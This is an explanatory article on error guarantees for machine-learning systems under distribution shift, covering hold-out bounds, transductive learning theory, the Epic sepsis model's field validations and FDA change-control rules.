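# Performance guarantees for AI systems when deployment inputs shift: inductive and transductive approaches

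## What a performance guarantee covers and what it assumes

A performance guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical statement that puts an upper limit on how often the system will be wrong on a stated kind of input, provided certain conditions hold. Most such guarantees come from statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a finite set of examples can establish about other cases. The simplest one justifies ordinary testing, in which developers run a system on inputs with known answers, count the mistakes, and infer how it will do in use. This inference relies on simple conditions that often fail in practice. The inputs may differ from those in the test, their mix may keep changing, and operators may adjust the system after its evaluation.

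Suppose a filter sorts incoming messages into wanted and unwanted. Its developers collected messages, attached the correct answer, or label, to each, and used some to build the filter and others to test it. All these labelled messages came from the training distribution, P. (A distribution specifies how probable each possible input is.) The messages that the filter meets in use come from the deployment distribution, Q, which may differ from P and may change over time. The filter's error rate under either distribution is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a random message from that distribution. Users care about the error rate under Q, but a test on the labelled messages estimates the error rate under P.

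### The hold-out test

A hold-out test is an evaluation on labelled inputs that were not used to build or choose the system. Because the filter was built and chosen without these messages, whether it errs on each one is like a toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the filter's true error rate under P. An inequality published by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963 bounds the chance that the error rate measured on n independent test messages differs from the true rate by more than t. The upper bound is 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 1.4 percentage points for n = 10,000. If the filter errs on 2% of those 10,000 messages, its true error rate under P is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3.4%.

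Halving the margin takes four times as many labelled messages. The inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold at every possible error rate; for a rate near 2%, a direct binomial calculation gives a margin of about 0.3 points. Both calculations assume that the test messages are drawn independently from P and that the filter was final before the draw, but they don't depend on how the filter works, how many parameters it has or what P looks like. The 95% refers to repeated draws of the test set. Up to one test in twenty may give an error rate that is off by more than the margin, and the tester cannot tell from the result whether theirs is one of them.

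Suppose that the filter's true error rate under P is 2%, and that one message in a hundred is of an unusual type, perhaps in a language that was rare in the training data, on which the filter errs half the time. That type accounts for half a percentage point of the error. The other 1.5 points come from the remaining 99% of messages, so the filter errs on about 1.5% of those. If the unusual type then grows to 20% of traffic, the error rate rises to 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1.5%, or about 11%, even though the filter has not changed and the test was sound. A test on ten million messages would have estimated the error rate under P more precisely, at 2.0%, but it would not have predicted this rise, because the 1.4 points account only for chance in which messages were drawn from P.

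Someone who checked the unusual messages separately could have foreseen the problem from the test data. About 100 of the 10,000 test messages are of the unusual type, enough to estimate the filter's error rate on that type at 50%, give or take 14 points. That estimate can be used to calculate the error rate for any other mix, since each extra percentage point of unusual traffic adds roughly half a point of error. But this method works only for types that someone has identified beforehand and collected enough examples of, and it assumes that the filter's error rate within each type will stay the same.

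### How the inputs can shift

The change in the example is a covariate shift, meaning some inputs become more or less common while the correct answer for each input stays the same. For an input x with correct answer y, P(x) and Q(x) differ, but P(y|x) = Q(y|x).

Under label shift, the frequencies of the correct answers change while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same, so P(y) and Q(y) differ but P(x|y) = Q(x|y). Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift*, use the example of an epidemic, in which the share of infected people rises quickly but infected people show the same symptoms as before. For a classifier that infers infection from symptoms, they also calculate how far accuracy under P differs from accuracy under Q. Let p be the share of infected people under P and q the share under Q. Let tpr be the proportion of infected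 people whom the classifier correctly flags and tnr the proportion of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Label shift changes neither tpr nor tnr. Accuracy is tpr·p + tnr·(1 − p) under P and tpr·q + tnr·(1 − q) under Q, so accuracy under P minus accuracy under Q is (p − q)(tpr − tnr).

A classifier that correctly identifies 70% of infected people and 98% of healthy people has an accuracy of 96.6% when 5% of the people tested are infected. When 40% are infected, its accuracy falls by 9.8 points to 86.8%. Accuracy would stay the same only if the classifier did equally well on both groups, which is rarely the case.

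Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For example, the operator of the message filter might decide that a newsletter that used to count as wanted is now unwanted. The same messages arrive in the same proportions and the filter treats them as before, but its error rate rises. Because the inputs haven't changed, no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect a pure concept shift, so someone has to supply new labels. A covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, so unlabelled inputs can reveal it. Real changes tend to be mixtures, and the pure cases matter mainly because each calls for a different correction.

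### Inductive, transductive and online guarantees

Guarantees differ in which inputs they cover, and that decides what information they need.

An inductive guarantee bounds the error on unseen inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The hold-out bound is the simplest example. It covers any number of future messages, as long as they come from P. It needs only a labelled sample from P, so the messages need not be known in advance. An inductive guarantee can also cover a distribution other than P, but it then needs extra information relating that distribution to P.

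A transductive guarantee bounds the error on a particular finite set of inputs that is available, unlabelled, when the predictions are made. If the filter works through a queue of 10,000 messages each night, a transductive guarantee limits the number of mistakes in tonight's queue but not in tomorrow's. In exchange, the method may use the whole queue before making any predictions. Volpi and colleagues propose a transductive procedure, though it produces an estimate rather than a bound. For each new batch, it estimates without labels how accurate each of several ready-made classifiers would be, then applies the one with the highest estimate. The output is a set of predictions for that batch rather than a general rule. They report better accuracy than the usual method, which chooses a classifier by cross-validation on old data. However, their test batches, drawn at random from 25 public datasets,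 satisfy label shift by construction, so the benefit they found depends on the shift being of that kind.

Inductive guarantees usually include two numbers, a level of error and the probability of achieving it. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes transductive guarantees with only one, the probability of error that the user will tolerate. This simpler form suits predictions made for one input at a time, while bounds for a whole batch generally use both numbers.

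An online guarantee bounds the total error over a sequence of inputs for a learner that gets feedback and updates as it goes. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate filters, and one of them is always right, but nobody knows which. For each message, the learner takes a majority vote among the candidates that have made no mistakes so far, and then a user reveals the correct answer. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. After nine mistakes, only the perfect candidate can remain, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long the sequence is. This argument assumes nothing about the distribution of messages, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them and changes their mix daily. It does require the correct answer after every message, and it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so they could fall on the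 nine messages that matter most. If no candidate is perfect, theorists instead bound the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed candidate.

### Vapnik's setting

*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, 2006) traces the transductive idea to 1974 work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two founders of statistical learning theory. Vapnik wanted to avoid solving a larger problem than necessary. For example, building a rule for every possible message is a larger task than finding answers for 10,000 particular messages. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston, 1999) describes the usual approach as seeking "a more general solution than is required". In a conference tutorial, Cherkassky (2007) lists this maxim as the "Keep-It-Direct Principle", which is never to solve a harder, more general problem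 as an intermediate step.

*Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) sets out Vapnik's exact formulation of the problem step by step. From a finite pool of m + u arbitrary points, m are drawn uniformly at random and their labels revealed. This draw is the only element of chance. The learner sees the m labelled points and the u unlabelled ones, then chooses a classifier, which is scored by the share of mistakes it makes on the u points.

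When the labelled part of a pool is chosen at random, the number of a fixed filter's mistakes that land in it follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many red balls turn up in a handful from an urn. For example, if half of a pool of 20,000 messages is labelled and the filter errs on 400 messages in the whole pool, the error rates on the two halves differ by less than 0.4 percentage points in about 95% of splits. Vapnik's bound combines exact hypergeometric probabilities over all the classifiers that the learner might choose. Derbeko and colleagues describe it as rather tight but hard to interpret, since a computer has to tabulate it.

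The pool may contain anything, but the setting does not allow for shift, because a random split makes the labelled and unlabelled parts resemble each other. For example, a pool might combine 10,000 labelled messages from before the change in traffic, about 100 of them unusual, with 10,000 unlabelled messages from after it, about 2,000 of them unusual. A random split would put about 1,050 of the 2,100 unusual messages in each half, and would rarely miss that figure by more than 70 or so. The actual halves miss it by 950. They were not produced by a random split, so a bound whose only source of probability is the random split does not apply to them.

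Vapnik also considered a second setting, in which the labelled and unlabelled points are drawn independently from the same distribution P. The assumption of no shift is explicit here. He showed that a bound proved for the random split also holds in this setting, provided that the bound does not depend on what is in the pool.

### What the unlabelled points are worth

Derbeko and colleagues thought it plausible that transduction, where the learner sees the test inputs in advance, is easier than induction, but they knew of no formal result showing this. When nothing shifts, whether seeing those inputs helps depends on a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is.

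The VC dimension, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose each message has a single numerical score and the filter blocks messages whose score lies in some interval. If two messages have different scores, an interval can cover neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both, which are all four possible labellings. With three messages, no interval can cover the outer two and leave out the middle one, so intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. The fraction of labellings that intervals can produce shrinks quickly as points are added. Ten points have 1,024 possible labellings, and intervals can produce 56 of them.

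This is what makes learning from a finite sample possible. Assume that some classifier in the class is right on every point, which theorists call the realizable case, and that the learner picks any classifier that makes no mistake on the m labelled points. A bad classifier could slip through by luck. For one particular classifier with an error rate above ε on the unlabelled part, the chance of a clean record on the labelled part is at most about exp(−εm/2). Classifiers that label the whole pool of N = m + u points identically count as one, and a class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most (eN/d)^d ways, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Multiplying the two numbers and setting the product equal to δ, the tolerated chance of failure, gives

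error on the unlabelled part ≤ 2(d·ln(eN/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

*Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, 2016) proves this for pools in which the unlabelled part is at least as large as the labelled one. The standard inductive bound, for future inputs from P, has the same form with ln m in place of ln N and slightly different constants. With 10,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled messages and δ = 5%, the formula gives an error of at most 0.5% for intervals. For a class with d = 1,000, it gives 80%, which is too high to be useful. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee is weaker still, because the excess error over the best classifier shrinks only in proportion to √(d/m). The hold-out bound does not contain d, which is why developers of large models rely on testing and seldom on learning bounds.

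Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz then show that a transductive method cannot do fundamentally better. For every such method there is a realizable problem on which its expected error is at least (d − 1)/(16m), again with at least as many unlabelled points as labelled ones. The best inductive methods also achieve an error of order d/m, without using the unlabelled inputs. The proof takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, fills the pool with copies of them, and sets the correct answer for each of the d by a fair coin flip. After the random split, some of the rarer inputs will have all their copies in the unlabelled part. The learner has access to these inputs and the number of copies of each, but it has no information about their correct answers, so it errs on them half the time.

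Yang (2026), in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, improves the upper bound for the ordinary method, which chooses the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. This narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds in the random-split setting to a factor of ln(em/d). Yang also points to a randomized method that removes this factor.

A more direct argument for the equivalence shows where it relies on the absence of shift. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, credit the observation behind it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Applying an inductive method's rule to each point of a batch gives a transductive method. In the other direction, one can use a transductive method to label a single new input by splitting the labelled data at random into two halves, hiding the labels of one half, mixing the new input into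 that half, and running the method on the resulting batch. This leaves only half the labels for training. It works because the new input comes from P like all the others, so the method is no more likely to get it wrong than any other member of the batch. If the new input came from Q, the method could get it wrong even while labelling the rest of the batch correctly. For the realizable case, *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) describes the two models as equivalent up to low-order factors.

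These are worst-case results, so transductive methods can still do better on easier problems. Chapelle and colleagues compared a simple transductive method with standard inductive ones. On handwritten digits, the transductive method erred on 4.7% of test cases, against 5.5% for a support vector machine, then a leading technique. On six further datasets, the differences from the support vector machine were mostly a few tenths of a point, with one tie. Such gains depend on a link between where the inputs lie and what their labels are. If messages fall into two tight clusters and each cluster has a single correct answer, the unlabelled messages reveal the clusters, and two labels, one in each cluster, are enough to classify every message. The coin-toss construction has no such link. Chapelle and colleagues used random splits in all their comparisons, which therefore provide no evidence about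 shifted inputs.

A result by Montasser and colleagues suggests that the relative merits of inductive and transductive learning may change when test inputs stop resembling training inputs. They let an adversary alter each test input within set limits. The reduction from inductive to transductive learning then fails, because a single new input no longer shows how the adversary would have altered the rest of a batch. Their transductive method needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, while the best known inductive guarantee needs a number exponential in it. The comparison is not quite fair, as they point out, because the transductive guarantee is relative to the best classifier facing a stronger adversary, typically one that can alter inputs twice as much. The gap between known bounds also does not prove that inductive methods must do worse. Still, the result is a reason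 to reconsider using unlabelled test inputs when P and Q differ.

### What deployment changes

The hold-out bound and the learning bounds assume that the inputs in use come from P. The growth of unusual messages from 1% to 20% violates that assumption, but the test result does not show this. The operator has to detect the change another way, such as by comparing old and new inputs, collecting fresh labels, or using a system built to abstain (give no answer) on inputs unlike those it trained on.

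The hold-out bound also assumes that the system in use is the one the developers tested. Changing the parameters or thresholds after the evaluation produces a different classifier, and the measured 2% error rate does not apply to it. If the old and retuned filters give different answers on 3% of messages from P, their error rates under P can differ by at most 3 percentage points, so the new rate is between 0 and 5%. The operator can estimate this disagreement without labels by running both versions on a sample of messages. However, the possible differences in error rate add up over many rounds of tuning, and if the operator picks each new threshold by its score on the old test messages, those messages are no longer independent of the filter.

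In practice, the two violations tend to occur together. When a change in traffic causes complaints to rise, the operator will retune the filter. The old test then describes a filter that is no longer running and a mix of messages that has since changed. A new hold-out test on 10,000 recent messages would restore the 1.4-point margin for the retuned filter, on traffic like that of the weeks the messages came from, but would require labelling all 10,000.

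## A sepsis warning model in hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection gets out of control. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise in its first hours, so many hospitals run software that searches patients' records for warning signs. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by Epic Systems, which also supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues think the model may be the most widely used machine-learning model in medicine (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Researchers have measured its performance in use at many hospitals, and Epic has since released a second version that each hospital can retune.

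The first version, released in 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting, so that the model follows the quirks of the training data less closely. The inputs come from the patient's electronic record and include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses.

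*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Every hospital then used the same weights. The training distribution P was therefore the mix of patients and record-keeping habits at those three systems, and each hospital had its own deployment distribution Q.

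Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases that the model catches against the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

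### The validation at Michigan

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had supplied none of the training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues reviewed the records of 38,455 hospitalizations there, involving 27,697 patients, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalization as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or 7%.

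The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed 1,709. Only 12% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis (its precision), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases the model detected, and only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics.

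Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The objection is weak because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Michigan's operations committee had also chosen an alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

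Chance can't explain the gap either, because with so many hospitalizations, the 95% confidence interval for the Michigan AUC is only 0.62 to 0.64. Later work on the first version mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three studies totaling 922,754 patients or encounters, and attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. In two county emergency departments in Houston, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*).

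### When COVID-19 changed the patients

In the spring of 2020, the mix of hospital patients changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the 24 hospitals' combined patient count fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and was 23% two weeks later.

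Part of this rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to 953 out of 6,634, or 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker than the earlier ones or ill in a different way.

Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the chair of the committee that made the decision, attributes the problem to a change in what the symptoms meant. A fever that used to point towards bacterial sepsis now often came from the new virus. For a model without an input that distinguishes the two,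 this is a concept shift as well as a covariate shift, because the correct output for the same inputs has changed.

However, Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the new patients were in real danger. The study by Kamran and colleagues at Michigan covers October 2018 to December 2020, including the first pandemic months, and found an AUC of 0.62, almost the same as the earlier 0.63. Most of its data predate the pandemic, so that average could hide a temporary drop. The hospitals could still tell at the time that the workload had become too large, because counting alerts requires no labels. Michigan later resumed alerts from the first version and was using it when it switched to the second in late 2024.

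### Why the developer's figure was higher

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's opened before the pandemic, so it needs another explanation, and the obvious candidate is a difference in patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model's performance varied with the sepsis rate and the complexity of patients' illnesses. Complexity matters partly because it is harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the model and measured an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that admits sicker patients can therefore have a lower AUC even if the model is no worse at assessing any individual record.

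The definition of sepsis also differed. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that is imprecise and of little clinical use. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions using the same patients and scores. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on a Medicare quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the most common definition in clinical research), and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance criteria. They also cite a 2023 study that validated the first version of the model using diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. That study took place at other hospitals, so the definition may not be the only reason for its higher figure.

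Changes in how hospitals record data can alter both the inputs and the labels, even when patients' health stays the same. Finlayson and colleagues list several ways this happens. A hospital may switch to a new set of diagnosis codes, a software update may redefine a variable without anyone noticing, and higher payments for treating sepsis have led to more recorded diagnoses of it. Nobody has measured how much these changes contributed at Michigan, though Singh points out that billing practices vary between services and hospitals.

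Treatment is the cause with the clearest evidence. The first version uses antibiotics as an input, and Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders these, the order enters the record and the score rises. The prediction then looks accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

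Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They kept the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same and varied only which scores they counted. With all scores up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87 and the sensitivity 79%. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the sensitivity to 38%. When they also excluded scores recorded after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis (antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test), the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, such a sign appeared before the patient met the formal criteria. The earlier scores were also based on less information, which accounts for some of the drop.

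Changing the cut-off time alone moved the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures, so it is hard to read that gap as a measure of how much the patients differed. A hold-out test on a million more patients at Epic's three sites, with the same codes and timing, would have confirmed Epic's figure, because the test measured how well the model predicts something other than what hospitals wanted to know.

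Once a model is in use, its alerts also affect the outcome data. A patient who gets antibiotics early because of an alert may never develop sepsis, and the correct alert then counts as a false alarm. An alert can also lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count as evidence of infection under some definitions, so the alert appears correct because of the care it prompted. These effects bias the measured accuracy in opposite directions. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (I.M. Matters, 2023) describes a simulation based on intensive-care data, which suggests that using predictive models can impair their own later performance and that of other models.

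### Refitting the model to each hospital

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the previous ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. Epic fixes the design and the list of inputs, but each hospital can fit the trees to its own past patients. This brings the training distribution P closer to the deployment distribution Q, at least at the time of fitting.

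Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each fitted the second version to local data. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new one did better everywhere, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. For each site they also found the threshold at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases:

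| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Other patients wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The thresholds differ too much for one hospital to safely copy another's. The sepsis rate also affects the last column. MetroHealth wrongly flagged patients without sepsis at a third of Oregon's rate, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct because so few of its patients had sepsis. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate, with its own sensitivity and false-flag rate unchanged, its precision would have been about 50%.

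At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues fitted the second version to about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. They then ran it on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, with the scores hidden from clinicians so the alerts could not influence treatment. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and weekly measurements showed no decline over the five and a half months, during which the model was not changed. At a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the model detected 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, with a precision of 11%. Dutta and colleagues also cite a 2025 validation by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, where the second version had an AUC of 0.90 and the first 0.77.

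Label leakage seems to be a smaller problem than before, but not a solved one. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUCs dropped by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition when they excluded scores after an order for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate test.

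It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from local fitting, because the second version also has a different design and target, and all four systems in the multicentre study had fitted it locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested the second version without local fitting on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86, well within the range of the fitted versions. None of these studies ran fitted and unfitted versions on the same patients, which a proper comparison would require.

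Tuttle and colleagues also question the usual way of calculating the AUC, which takes one score per hospitalization. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. A doctor who receives an alert does not know which group the patient belongs to. When they tested, hour by hour, how well current scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, a common remedy for alert fatigue, reduced the average AUC to 0.53. Other researchers who evaluated individual predictions found higher values, such as 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, but they pooled predictions from all hours. Sepsis is most common soon after admission, so pooled figures may partly reflect how long a patient has been in hospital.

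The 2021 results describe the first version of the model. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using that version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second. There is little evidence that either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that, a before-and-after comparison of the first version with a high risk of bias.

### Rules for software that keeps changing

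A hospital that refits its model every year needs a new test each time, and regulators face the same difficulty with medical software in general. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of an authorised device. Since December 2022, federal law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which covers a set of future changes in advance. The Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review, so it never had such a plan.

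In its final guidance for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether it will be the same at every site. The manufacturer must also give a protocol for making and testing each change. The protocol covers where new data will come from, how test data will stay separate from training data, how retraining will work, which results an update must achieve, and how users will learn of the update. The manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

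For a sepsis model, the plan might allow a yearly refit to each hospital's records, with the inputs and design unchanged. The manufacturer would test each refit on the latest three months of patients, held out of training, and release it only if the AUC exceeded 0.80 and precision was no lower than the running version's. It would record any failures. A refit that passed would need no new submission. The plan would not cover extending the model to children or adding doctors' notes as an input. Those changes would fall under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or alters the intended use in a major way. Changing the plan itself, for example by lowering the required AUC, would generally require one too.

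Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act contains a similar but shorter provision. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

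A plan of this kind provides little more assurance about future patients than a series of hold-out tests, each with the usual limits. The FDA's guidance does not require a mathematical guarantee that limits how much harm an update can do. The tests can also be imprecise at a small hospital. With 12,000 encounters a year and a sepsis rate of 2%, three months of data contain about 60 sepsis cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a margin of about 12 points either way. Repeated testing also raises the chance that a poor update passes. If a manufacturer tries twenty poor refits, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

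The promise is also limited because patients can change after a refit passes its test. A refit that passed in February 2020 would have been scoring very different patients by April. A plan may include monitoring, which can detect such changes sooner, but sepsis labels depend on what doctors do and arrive only after the event. The protocol also has to specify which scores count. If it includes scores from after treatment has begun, a refit can pass by learning when doctors order antibiotics.

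## Estimating error on a new distribution without its labels

Hospitals learn a patient's outcome only after the model has scored the patient, and lenders wait months to find out who defaults, but both have the new inputs immediately. Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers used on a distribution Q that differs from their training distribution P. Much of this research concerns what an operator can conclude from labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q.

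A common case in the early work is a classifier that decides whether a product review is favourable. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) point out in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* that labelling reviews for every type of product is impractical. A developer might therefore train and test the classifier on book reviews (P) and use it on reviews of kitchen equipment (Q). Because reviewers complain about different things, such as plots in books and lids in kitchen equipment, the classifier's error rate on book reviews may be far lower than its error rate on kitchen equipment reviews.

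### Reweighting the old test

Importance weighting reuses the old test but weights each input x by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how common the input is in the new traffic relative to the test. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the idea in 2000 as a way to fit statistical models, and it also works for measuring error. To estimate the error rate under Q, the operator adds up the weights of the test inputs that the classifier got wrong and divides by the number of test inputs. An input turns up in the test with probability P(x) and counts Q(x)/P(x) times, so on average it contributes Q(x), its share of the new traffic. If the correct answers have not changed (the covariate shift assumption), the weighted error rate on average equals the error rate under Q.

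In the message filter example, unusual messages grew from 1% to 20% of traffic, so each gets a weight of 20. The others fell from 99% to 80% and get a weight of about 0.81. In a test on 10,000 messages, the filter errs on about 50 of the 100 unusual messages and about 150 of the 9,900 others. The weighted error rate is (50 × 20 + 150 × 0.81)/10,000, or about 11%, which is the filter's actual error rate on the new traffic.

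The estimate is less precise than a test on 10,000 new messages would be. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 2,150, so the 10,000 old messages provide roughly as much information as 2,150 new ones. Even this figure is too high, because the formula doesn't account for where the mistakes fall, and most of the weighted error comes from about 50 unusual messages. Calculating the variance directly gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, about the same as an ordinary test on 500 new messages.

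The operator can estimate the weights without sorting messages into types by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones, using equal numbers of each and no labels. In that pool, 20 of every 21 unusual messages are new, so a well-calibrated classifier will give such a message 20-to-1 odds of being new, and those odds are the weight. Because the weights depend only on the inputs, the operator can reuse them to score a retuned filter, provided the retuning did not use the test messages. The resulting estimate also applies to future messages from Q, but if the mix changes again, the operator needs new weights. Statisticians also use such weights to adjust prediction sets, which contain several possible answers instead of one.

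The method fails when a type of input never occurs in the test data. Suppose that 20% of the new traffic is in a format that did not exist before. P(x) is zero for these messages, so their weight is undefined. The old types get a weight of 0.8, and the weighted error rate is 1.6%. The true rate could be anything from 1.6% to 21.6%, depending on how the filter handles the new format. The weights should average 1, so their average of 0.8 is a warning sign. However, many practitioners divide by the total weight to reduce the variance, which hides the warning and gives an estimate of 2%.

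A format that is very rare under P causes almost the same trouble. If one old message in 100,000 has the format, each such message has a weight of 20,000, and about 90% of tests on 10,000 messages contain none of them. Those tests again give about 1.6%. If a test contains one and the filter gets it wrong, the estimate exceeds 200%. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but the operator has only one. Reviews are an extreme case because almost every review is a unique combination of words. Nobody can estimate Q(x)/P(x) for a whole review without strong assumptions about which features matter.

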